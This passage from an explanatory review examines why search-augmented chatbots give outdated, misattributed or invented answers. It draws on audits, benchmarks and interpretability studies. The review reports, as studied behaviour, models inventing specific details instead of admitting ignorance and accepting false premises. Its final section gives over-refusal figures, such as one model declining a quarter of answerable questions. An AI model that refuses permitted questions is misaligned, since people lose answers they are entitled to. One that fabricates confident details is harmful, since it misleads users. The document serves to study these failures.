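| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The model misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The model confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The model dropped a word such as "proposed" |

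The first two categories make up the 71.5% of errors that Suzgun and colleagues assign to retrieval. The labels are approximate, because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. For 9.4%, each judge chose a different category, so a fixed order of priority determined the label.

Some of the answers counted as errors may not be false. A BBC article put the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek* at about six million. Grok 4 found the figures for each season, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose "five million", which was marked wrong.

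### The gap in Hindi

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Their average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. GPT-5's results suggest that the gap comes from search. Without search, the model answered roughly 60% of the Hindi questions correctly, about the same as for the US and Canadian questions. Search added about 31 points for the US and Canada but only 15 for Hindi.

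The citations fit this explanation. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For a question about what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian, the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language sources gave 10% to 12%, and the models took their answer from those. Many other failures concerned village incidents or local officials that English-language media hardly cover, so a story that is easy to find in Hindi can be obscure in English.

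Part of the gap has other causes. The Hindi service publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled less well in every language. Comparing only education stories narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers also sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English-language results. Someone in India might therefore get better answers.

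### Questions that contain a mistake

A system can also go wrong before its first search if the question contains an error. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in questions from the US and Canadian service and offered "Insufficient information to answer" as a sixth option. One altered question asked what percentage of the Project 2025 policies the White House had started or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation. The article gave 53%, but credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform.

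The four chatbots in this test scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions. On 100 altered questions each, they did much worse:

| Chatbot | Chose the right option | Pointed out the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The scoring partly explains why Claude noticed so many mistakes but still scored only 46%. In the Project 2025 example, a model that explained who really produced the estimate and then chose 53% would lose the mark, even though its reply would help a reader. GPT-5's result is harder to excuse, because it accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The test covers only four days of English-language news, and the researchers wrote the mistakes to be subtle, so the scores don't show how often ordinary questions mislead a chatbot.

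When facts change, however, people will make such mistakes on their own. Someone who last followed Kelderby Town in October might ask which formation Martin Oakes will use on Saturday. The outdated name can then enter the search query and bring up old pages that seem to confirm it. The question Walters and colleagues asked a deployed model about PayPal's former chief executive had the same weakness.

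### Rerunning the failures

Hu and colleagues studied facts that typically change over days or weeks. Their TREKBench-Wild uses the same 144 questions as their test of misleading pages, but lets the models search the live web. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 70.1%, compared with 48.6% without search. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 64.6%.

To explain the failures, they developed a method called TREKTrace. For each question, it starts with the "gold" pages, which are known to contain the evidence for the answer. It then applies two tests:

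1. *The retrieval test* checks whether the gold pages' addresses appear in the search results. If they don't, a language model looks for the same facts on the other pages that the search returned. If the facts are missing there too, it reads the queries. Reasonable queries mean that retrieval failed, while queries about the wrong person, date or fact mean that the failure came before retrieval.
2. *The reruns* test whether the model can use the evidence. It first answers again from the gold pages alone, and a wrong answer counts as an "interpretation" failure. If it answers correctly, it tries once more with the original search results, plus any gold evidence they lacked. A wrong answer at this point counts as "distraction".

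The researchers do the reruns even when retrieval has failed, so one wrong answer can receive two labels. Suppose a chatbot names Martin Oakes after a sensible search misses the club's announcement, which is a retrieval failure. Given only the announcement, the model answers "Anna Lindqvist", but when the researchers add the announcement to the old match reports, it answers "Martin Oakes" again. The original error is therefore also a case of distraction, and better search alone would not have corrected it.

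Hu and colleagues report the results for the two best models as percentages. Together with their significance tests, the percentages imply these counts:

| Where the failure occurred | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only after retrieval | 13 | 20 |
| Both after retrieval and earlier | 3 | 6 |
| Only during or before retrieval | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 26 |

Of GPT-5.4's 18 failures, 16 (89%) occurred after retrieval, as did all of Gemini's. By this test, perfect search would have corrected only two of GPT-5.4's failures and none of Gemini's. Most of the failures after retrieval were cases of distraction, although interpretation failures became more common on the harder question sets.

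The counts in the table are small and cover fewer than half of GPT-5.4's 43 wrong answers. Hu and colleagues excluded failures caused by a faulty answer key or a grading mistake, which probably account for most of the rest. In 76% of the faulty keys, the answer had changed since the key was written. GPT-5.4's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 70.1%.

Luck may also inflate the count of distractions, because a model that gets a hard question right half the time could pass the first rerun and fail the second. Two people reviewed 94 failures and agreed closely with TREKTrace's labels, but they judged the recorded reruns, so their agreement doesn't rule this out.

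### Why the two audits disagree

The two studies differ most obviously in their questions. Suzgun and colleagues ask for details that appear in few articles, so finding one is often the hard part. Hu and colleagues, who take nearly half of their questions from SealQA, ask about facts with many dated versions. A search on one of these questions will probably find plenty of relevant material, including the answer, and leave the model to choose between conflicting pages. On this account, systems fail mainly at retrieval when facts are obscure and mainly after retrieval when facts change.

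The studies also define retrieval errors differently. The news study counts "source divergence" as a retrieval problem, but TREKTrace might count some of these cases as distraction. One question was about the budget per episode of the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry*. The BBC had reported less than C$5 million, or US$3.6 million. Claude found two sources with the Canadian figure and another that gave "$3.6 million", then chose C$3.6 million. Suzgun and colleagues present this as a failure of retrieval and grounding, even though the search had returned the right figure.

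If every case of source divergence were counted as a failure after retrieval, such failures would make up 52% of the errors in the news study, and retrieval failures would make up 39%. But at least 80% of those cases would have to be reclassified for failures after retrieval to become the larger group. That seems unlikely, because the category also includes many answers like the one about Indian mariners, where the model relied on a different source. The definitions probably explain only part of the disagreement.

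Answers based only on search snippets also make it harder to tell which stage failed. TREKTrace's retrieval test can pass because the right URL appeared in the results, even if the model never opened the page. A judge who sees only that the model lacked the detail might reasonably call the same case a retrieval failure.

Suzgun and colleagues also didn't rerun the failed questions with the right article. They conclude that models almost always extract the right answer once they have the right source, but they can't tell whether this would hold for the questions where the models missed the source. Those questions may be harder in other ways, as in the calculation with easy and hard halves.

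The studies also tested different models. In the news study, GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, produced about 43% of the errors and GPT-5 another 21%, so the 71.5% figure mostly describes the two weakest chatbots. TREKTrace's main result covers only the two strongest models, both at a high reasoning setting. The balance between stages also varies by model. Among the news chatbots, Gemini 3 Pro overrode its evidence in 21% of its errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the others.

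Search tools matter at least as much. Hu and colleagues gave two models the same questions with different tools:

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Anthropic's | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's | 70.1% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.4 did worse with any search tool other than OpenAI's than it did with no search at all. Changing the tool can lower a model's score by 27 points or more, so retrieval is clearly not a solved problem. GPT-5.4 may work best with the tool its developer built for it, and it had to reach Anthropic's tool through another model. But TREKTrace examined GPT-5.4's failures only with OpenAI's search, so it describes the errors that remain when search works unusually well. Gemini also used OpenAI's search in this test because its own tool doesn't reveal its results, so Gemini's score is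 a poor guide to Google's product.

The disagreement probably comes mainly from the type of question, and partly from the weaker models in the news study. However, neither audit varied obscurity and change separately. Repeating TREKTrace's reruns on the BBC questions would be a good test. If the models answered correctly once the article was added to their original results, the retrieval explanation would hold for obscure details. A question about Kelderby's coach could still fail at both stages, because the search has to find one local report and the model then has to use it over several seasons of old ones.

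### How often deployed assistants are out of date

The largest audit by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a link that didn't support the claim, which affected 31% of the answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%.

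The 45% is therefore not the share of answers that were false. The 20% is also not the share that were outdated, because the EBU (2025) counts both invented details and outdated information as accuracy problems in its press release. The full report describes outdated information as one of the most common problems but doesn't give it a separate rate in its main accuracy results.

Its examples show that assistants can give outdated answers even about well-known facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, more than a month after his death. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer, so it evidently had the information it needed and failed after retrieval. In another answer, Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article as though it were current, reporting that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

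Questions about developing stories also led to more problems than questions with settled answers. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Both subjects were widely reported, so obscurity is unlikely to explain the difference. Change isn't the only possible cause, however, because death tolls are often uncertain and sources may disagree about them.

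The wording of the questions may have made outdated answers more likely. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, which could steer a search towards an old article in one archive when another outlet had a newer one. The assistants have also changed since the questions were asked, when ChatGPT was still using GPT-4o.

An earlier BBC study allows a rough comparison over time. Among answers that BBC journalists evaluated, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop could be due to chance. The first round also used paid versions of some assistants, while the second used only free versions.

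The broadcasters have been looking for ways to continue the audit on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* page. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the 2025 figures and cited a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

The February 2026 news study doesn't provide the missing rate either. Its judges labelled only 27 of the 12,600 answers (about 0.2%) as confused about time or outdated. Suzgun and colleagues consider this an undercount because many cases of source divergence also involved confused dates. More importantly, a fact that first appeared that morning usually has no older version for a chatbot to repeat. To measure how often assistants give outdated answers, an audit would have to ask about facts that had recently replaced older ones, as Walters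 and colleagues did.

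## Why models invent specific details instead of stopping

When the search finds nothing useful and the weights don't hold the fact, a model can still avoid an error by saying that it doesn't know. Often it invents a precise answer instead. Asked who designed Kelderby Town's main stand, it might make up an architect and a year of completion. This usually happens because the fact is obscure and the model may have no answer at all, whereas it often has an old answer to repeat when a fact has changed.

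### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Asked to name an architect connected with Kelderby Town, a model that has never come across the club may well reply that it doesn't recognise it. A model that has seen the name in a few league tables is more likely to invent an answer, because the name is familiar but league tables don't mention architects.

The share of questions a model gets wrong is the share it answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are false. With invented figures, the three cases might look like this:

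| | Questions answered | Answers that are false | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Faintly familiar name | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Well-known name | 99% | 5% | 5% |

If a few mentions in the training data are enough to make a model answer but not enough to teach it the facts, it will make the most errors about moderately popular entities. In Sun and Chen's results, DeepSeek-V3, answering from memory, gave slightly more wrong answers about these entities than about popular or obscure ones. But each group had only about 200 questions, so chance could easily explain the differences.

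*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with short questions about real but little-known items, namely artworks from local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and used the same templates to ask about invented artworks and papers. One question asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents a nonexistent work by "Aisha K. Belmonte". Models tended to hallucinate about the real items and were more likely to decline when the item was invented.

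Fan and colleagues suggest that real but obscure things leave some traces in the training text, while invented things leave no consistent trace. This would give the model an incentive to guess about obscure things, because it might be right. *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the HalluHard project's website, calls these obscure cases a "dangerous middle zone", where the question seems answerable and the model fills in the most likely details.

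This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't measure how familiar each item was to each model. A model could also treat some invented items as fake simply because their names sound made up, such as the mountain Everbriar and the protein Translocase-Z in the wider set of 350 questions. A reasonable chance of being right doesn't explain every guess either. For example, one question requires the DOI (a unique identifying code) of a paper with six citations, and a model that hasn't memorized the code has almost no chance of guessing it.

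Thinking before answering made GPT-5.2 decline more often, especially on the real but obscure items. In the DeepSeek models, it had the opposite effect.

### How HalluHard tests cited claims

The main HalluHard test, published in February 2026, uses longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question ends with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

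The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. Most of these papers were available when the models were trained, and what a paper reported doesn't change afterwards, so this part of the test concerns obscure facts rather than changing ones. Fan and colleagues also exclude errors caused by outdated training data from their definition of hallucination. The legal part is less clear-cut because one of its question types deals with changes in the law.

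The main results combine the little-cited papers with the famous ones, so they don't show how much obscurity raises the error rate. But even a famous paper contains many details that hardly anyone repeats elsewhere.

For law, research and medicine, software checks the replies in four steps:

1. A language model extracts individual claims that come with a citation, and the researchers sample up to five from each reply.
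2. A planner searches the web in up to five rounds and fetches the text of promising pages, including PDFs.
3. The software selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge, GPT-5-mini with thinking, decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

The claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either test. SAFE, an older method, relied on search snippets, which often omit the relevant passage. Reading the source itself helps, although the judge still sees only selected parts of a long paper.

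Under the instructions for legal claims, the judge must reject a reference if any detail is wrong, such as the year, and must reject content that the source supports only in part. The instructions for research and medicine are similar. A true statement also fails if the cited source doesn't contain it, so a 60% hallucination rate doesn't mean that 60% of the claims are false.

Two postgraduate students checked the judge on about 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content, so some of these cases were hard for people too. The sample is small, but it suggests the content rates are less reliable than the reference rates.

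Coding replies seldom cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages and functions that don't exist. A reply fails if it contains even one invented function.

These are the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search:

| | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 with thinking, search |
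|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average failure rate, with most of the improvement in research and medicine. With search, Opus did slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The average also mixes two measures, the share of claims that fail and, for coding, the share of whole replies that fail.

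In May 2026, HalluHard still described these two models with search as the strongest configurations. Newer models very probably do better. In the original results, the average hallucination rate without search fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 with thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2.

### What makes a reply riskier

The coding results also suggest that obscurity matters. Python, the most widely used of the four languages tested, had the lowest or joint lowest rate of invention in 16 of the 17 model configurations. GPT-5 without thinking invented something in 28.7% of its replies about Python and 62.0% of its replies about Elixir, a much less common language. The difference was much smaller for Opus without search, at 20.0% for Python and 23.3% for Elixir.

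The questions themselves may contribute to invented details. One question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular way of keeping a cluster of computers in sync. If only three exist, a model that follows the instruction has to invent two. The same could happen if someone asked for Kelderby Town's last five coaches and the retrieved pages named only three.

More reasoning effort doesn't necessarily reduce hallucination. On the legal questions, raising Opus's effort from low to high left its hallucination rate almost unchanged (46.2% at low, 44.8% at high), while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. A longer reply with the same error rate per claim contains more wrong details.

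Hallucinations also became more common in later replies, except in coding, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. In research conversations, 34 of the 166 faulty references in GPT-5.2's first replies appeared again later, but only 10 of Opus's 256 did. Direct repetition explains some of the problem for GPT-5.2 but very little for Opus.

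### A real source for an invented detail

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report that without search, 38.6% of Opus's claims had a faulty reference and 83.9% had content that the reference didn't support. With search, the figures were 7.0% and 29.5%. Many claims are counted in both figures, because a claim that cites a nonexistent source is also unsupported.

Subtracting the reference failures from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but say something the source doesn't support:

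| Research questions | Faulty reference | Correct reference, unsupported content | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed most of the faulty references for both models, but GPT-5.2 was almost as likely with search as without it to make an unsupported claim under a correct reference. The unsupported claims weren't necessarily the same in both cases. Search corrected some claims completely, and in others it probably replaced a faulty reference with a real one but left the content unsupported.

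In one example from the paper, a model generates the claim that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions by Wei and colleagues, covers diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. The citation to their 2024 paper is correct and most of the sentence is true, but "time-sensitive" is wrong because SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

Suppose the model had first written this sentence from memory and cited a paper with an invented title. A reader who looked for the paper would find nothing and might doubt the claim. With search, the model finds the real title, authors and year, and corrects the citation. It also finds a snippet about short factual questions, but the snippet doesn't mention whether the answers can change, so the model has no reason to remove "time-sensitive". That description is a natural guess because several well-known question sets do test changing facts.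 The citation is now correct but the description is still wrong, and the error is harder to notice because the link works and only someone who reads the paper's selection criteria will find the contradiction.

Opus may have gained more from search than GPT-5.2 because the two models chose different sources. Fan and colleagues report that Opus cited many more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models couldn't open directly from the search results. GPT-5.2 was therefore probably describing papers from their abstracts or snippets, much as the models in Walters and colleagues' experiments answered without opening a page. An encyclopaedia article is easier to read and summarise, but Kelderby Town may not have one.

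Models also invent details when they have the whole page. *Calling the AI bluff*, a September 2026 test by Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI agents, asked models to extract fields such as a product's price or an article's author. Some pages lacked the requested field but had a similar detail nearby, such as an old price or the name of a fact-checker. Overall, the sixteen models filled in 70.7% of the missing fields. GPT-6 Luna did so on 25 of 36 pages. When the researchers told the models to leave missing fields empty and not to guess, the overall rate fell to 20.2%.

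The test ran only once for each model, and without that instruction, some models may have assumed that every field needed a value. The test is still useful because retrieval can't have caused the errors. It also shows how a missing detail can lead to a stale answer, since a model that reports an old price as current has copied a real but outdated figure from the page.

### Internal signals for known entities

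Interpretability studies from 2024 and 2025, which try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, describe a mechanism that fits the pattern of partial familiarity. They propose that the model declines to answer by default but suppresses this refusal when an internal signal marks the entity as familiar. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as the discovery of entity-recognition circuits (groups of internal components that together perform a task) that produce hallucinations when they misfire.

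If this is right, the words "Kelderby Town" could trigger the signal on their own, even if the weights contain nothing about the stand. The signal would show only that the club's name appeared in the training data, not that the model can identify the architect. Once the refusal is suppressed, the model has to generate an answer, and the most probable continuation is a plausible name.

Nguyen and colleagues studied the decision to answer more broadly. A model chooses each word by giving every possible next token a score, known as a logit. They compared the highest score among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin a refusal, such as the start of "I don't know":

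margin = *z*(answer) − *z*(refusal)

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, for example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 and answered. Across all the tests, the sign of the margin, measured before the model generated anything, matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time on average.

They used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some needed several documents, one of which was missing. The last two kinds resemble cases where a search returns related pages without the necessary fact.

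If one answerable and one unanswerable question are picked at random, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time, so the models had some information about which questions they could answer. Yet the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. This part of the evidence is correlational.

### What happened when researchers changed the components

Nguyen and colleagues tested which components cause a model to answer or decline. They attached an adjustable gate to each component, which could reduce its output to zero or leave it unchanged. They trained the gates to make models answer or decline when they should, then applied pressure to open all the gates and, after that, to close them. They counted a component as promoting answers if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and as promoting refusals if its gate stayed closed despite pressure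 to open.

These components, a median of 5.2% of those in each model, make up the "Commit-Abstain Circuit". The ones that promote answers tend to come in earlier layers than the ones that promote refusal. Counting from the first layer, answer-promoting components outnumbered refusal-promoting ones by more than two to one at 60% to 70% of the way through each model, and the totals were nearly equal only towards the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that support for answering builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

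They then increased the output of each group by up to three times:

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger answer components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Stronger refusal components | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Because the researchers changed the components directly, their results are causal evidence that both groups affect whether a model answers or refuses. Strengthening refusal also made the models decline more questions they should have answered. Even multiplying the refusal components' output by 1,000 didn't eliminate unsupported answers, whereas multiplying the answer components' output by 10 almost eliminated unnecessary refusals.

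Another intervention, removing the first group of components, fits the explanation less well. It caused far more changes from declining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%), although removing components that only promote answers should make models decline more often. The models also became worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so Nguyen and colleagues infer that these components help make that distinction. The components therefore do more than promote answers, and the names of the two groups simplify what they do.

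The circuit also contains information that the model doesn't fully use. A small classifier trained on the circuit's activity chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone. The same kind of classifier, trained on an equal number of randomly chosen components outside the circuit, reached only about 69.4%. The gain seems to depend on which components the classifier reads, not just on the extra training.

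The two accounts differ on where the decision goes wrong. In the known-entity account, the model refuses by default, but a misleading recognition signal turns the refusal off. In the Commit-Abstain Circuit, support for an answer builds first, and refusal comes too late or is too weak to stop it. They could both be right, because the first concerns recognition of names and the second concerns questions that lack an answer. The first suggests making the recognition signal depend on the particular fact, while the second suggests strengthening the later refusal.

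Nguyen and colleagues excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, and the question about Kelderby's architect is answerable even if the model doesn't know the answer. They also didn't vary how familiar the subjects were, so their experiments can't show whether a faintly familiar name gives the answer components their early lead.

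## Does declining to answer reduce the errors?

A chatbot that lacks information about who designed Kelderby Town's main stand could decline to answer instead of making up a name. Declining more often removes wrong answers, but it also removes right ones, so the benefit depends on how well the system identifies the questions it would get wrong. It tends to do this fairly well when the search finds nothing useful, but badly when the search finds an outdated page.

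### A rule for when to decline

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, an answer earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is more than zero only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The system should answer if its chance of being right is above this threshold and decline if it is below. The threshold is 50% if *L* is 1, 80% if *L* is 4 and 90% if *L* is 9. CRAG and the AA-Omniscience index both set *L* at 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

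Most tests of language models have no penalty for a wrong answer, so *L* and the threshold are both 0, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after training because developers tune models to do well on such tests, so the models learn to guess when unsure, as students do on exams. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that the people who rate replies for use in training often prefer confident ones. Kalai and colleagues don't expect new hallucination tests to help much while the best-known tests still reward guessing, so they want the scoring of those tests to change.

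To see what declining can achieve, take a system that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its developers then make it decline 30 of them, 22 of which it would have got wrong:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Declines those 30 | 52 | 18 | 30 | 26% |
| Declines 30 at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 40% |

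Declining to answer some questions lowers the error rate among the system's answers from 40% to 26%, but the system also gives 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions. On a test that counts only right answers, its score would drop from 60% to 52%. If each wrong answer loses *L* points, the score changes from 60 − 40*L* to 52 − 18*L*, so declining is worthwhile if *L* is more than 8/22, or about 0.36.

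Declining to answer makes the remaining answers more reliable only if the system has some signal of which questions it will probably get wrong.

### When the documents don't contain the answer

One possible signal is whether the retrieved documents contain enough information. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call documents sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the documents sufficient. Relevance is a weaker condition, and Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* says relevance alone is the wrong thing to measure. A history of Kelderby Town that describes the stand without naming the architect is relevant but insufficient.

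A system can apply this label before replying because doing so doesn't require knowing the true answer. For the same reason, documents that support a wrong answer also count as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 sets of questions and documents by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of their labels after seeing the definition and one example. They also recorded how models answered the same questions. The documents were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52:

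| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient documents** | | | |
| Right | 84.1% | 82.5% | 85.7% |
| Declined | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| **Insufficient documents** | | | |
| Right | 9.6% | 23.1% | 9.6% |
| Declined | 50.0% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Wrong | 40.4% | 15.4% | 36.5% |

These 2024 models declined far more often when the documents were insufficient, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But Gemini and Claude still gave wrong answers to more than a third of those questions. On larger test sets, models with insufficient documents tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially on questions that combine several facts.

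Retrieval also made models decline less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Joren and colleagues find this paradoxical and suggest that any context makes a model more confident. But the figures appear to come from FreshQA, where the documents were sufficient to answer 77.4% of the questions, so a careful model should also have declined much less often with them.

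A system that declined whenever the documents were insufficient would lose many right answers. On the larger test sets, the strongest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient documents. Sometimes the model had the answer in memory, sometimes the documents supplied the one piece it lacked, and sometimes it guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question.

Joren and colleagues therefore combine the label with the model's confidence. They ask GPT and Gemini for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. A simple statistical model then uses the probability and the label to score how likely the answer is to be correct, and the system declines to answer when the score falls below a chosen threshold. A developer could set a higher threshold for medical questions than for questions about football.

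This increased the share of given answers that were right by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, Gemini gained more than 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions, the same share as in the worked example. The label did not improve results for the smaller Gemma 27B on a harder set.

### How searching affects refusals

A model with a search tool can keep searching instead of declining to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* measures this effect with 1,188 questions, half of which have no definite answer. Some are about the unknown (who won the 2030 World Cup?), some contain a mistake (how many eggs do tigers lay?) and some leave out a detail (what is the capital of Georgia?). The other half are answerable and similar in length and subject. The paper tests nine models on every question, first without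 search and then with up to ten searches of Wikipedia.

With search, models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's text gives these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.

Much of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. Search greatly improved most models' answers while only slightly weakening their refusals.

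When researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches, and its rate of correct refusals fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

Whether a model declines to answer seems to depend more on the content of the retrieved pages than on the number of searches. For each unanswerable question, a language model sorted the retrieved pages into those that supported some answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models declined 16% to 20% of the time when all the sorted pages supported an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated there was none.

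This comparison doesn't prove that the pages caused the refusals, because questions that many pages describe as unsolved are probably easy to recognise as unanswerable even without those pages. The researchers also tried adding ten invented documents per question, each indicating that the question had no answer. Correct refusals rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search rarely ranked these documents highly. Pages saying that a question has no answer hardly exist for obscure subjects, since nobody is likely to publish an article saying that the architect of Kelderby Town's stand is unknown.

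Changes to the prompt did more:

| Prompt | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Says that declining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Includes examples of good refusals | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Asks the model to judge first whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |

Half the questions in this test are unanswerable, which makes a 13-point gain for a 1.8-point loss look better than it would in a setting where such questions are rarer. If only 50 out of 1,000 real questions were unanswerable, the examples of good refusals would prevent about 7 wrong answers to those 50 and lose about 17 right answers to the other 950. Ignoring any wrong answers they prevent among the 950, the examples would be worth including only if avoiding one wrong answer mattered more than getting about 2.6 right answers.

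Models are more likely to decline when the documents plainly lack the answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small open models five passages that were related to the question but didn't contain the answer. When told to decline if the passages weren't enough, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. So when evidence is missing, a simple instruction can prevent most invented answers, at least in a model that also follows the instruction to use only the passages.

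### Declining too often

A model can also decline when the answer is in front of it. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, most of whom work for the Japanese company neoAI, tested this with 54 answerable questions about fictional companies, people and products. Because the subjects are fictional, models can't answer from memory, much as with a very obscure club. In another 60 questions, the evidence is missing, contradictory or cut off partway. The researchers asked everything in both Japanese and English. These are averages for the two languages:

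| Model | Handled the 60 unanswerable questions correctly | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining unanswerable questions, but it also refused a quarter of the answerable ones. GPT-5 was almost as good at declining unanswerable questions and refused only a quarter as many answerable ones as Claude did. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so making it more or less cautious would not close the gap. It would have to get better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

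A model's caution can depend on the language of the question. Claude needlessly declined 8 of 54 questions (14.8%) in Japanese and 20 of the same 54 (37.0%) in English.

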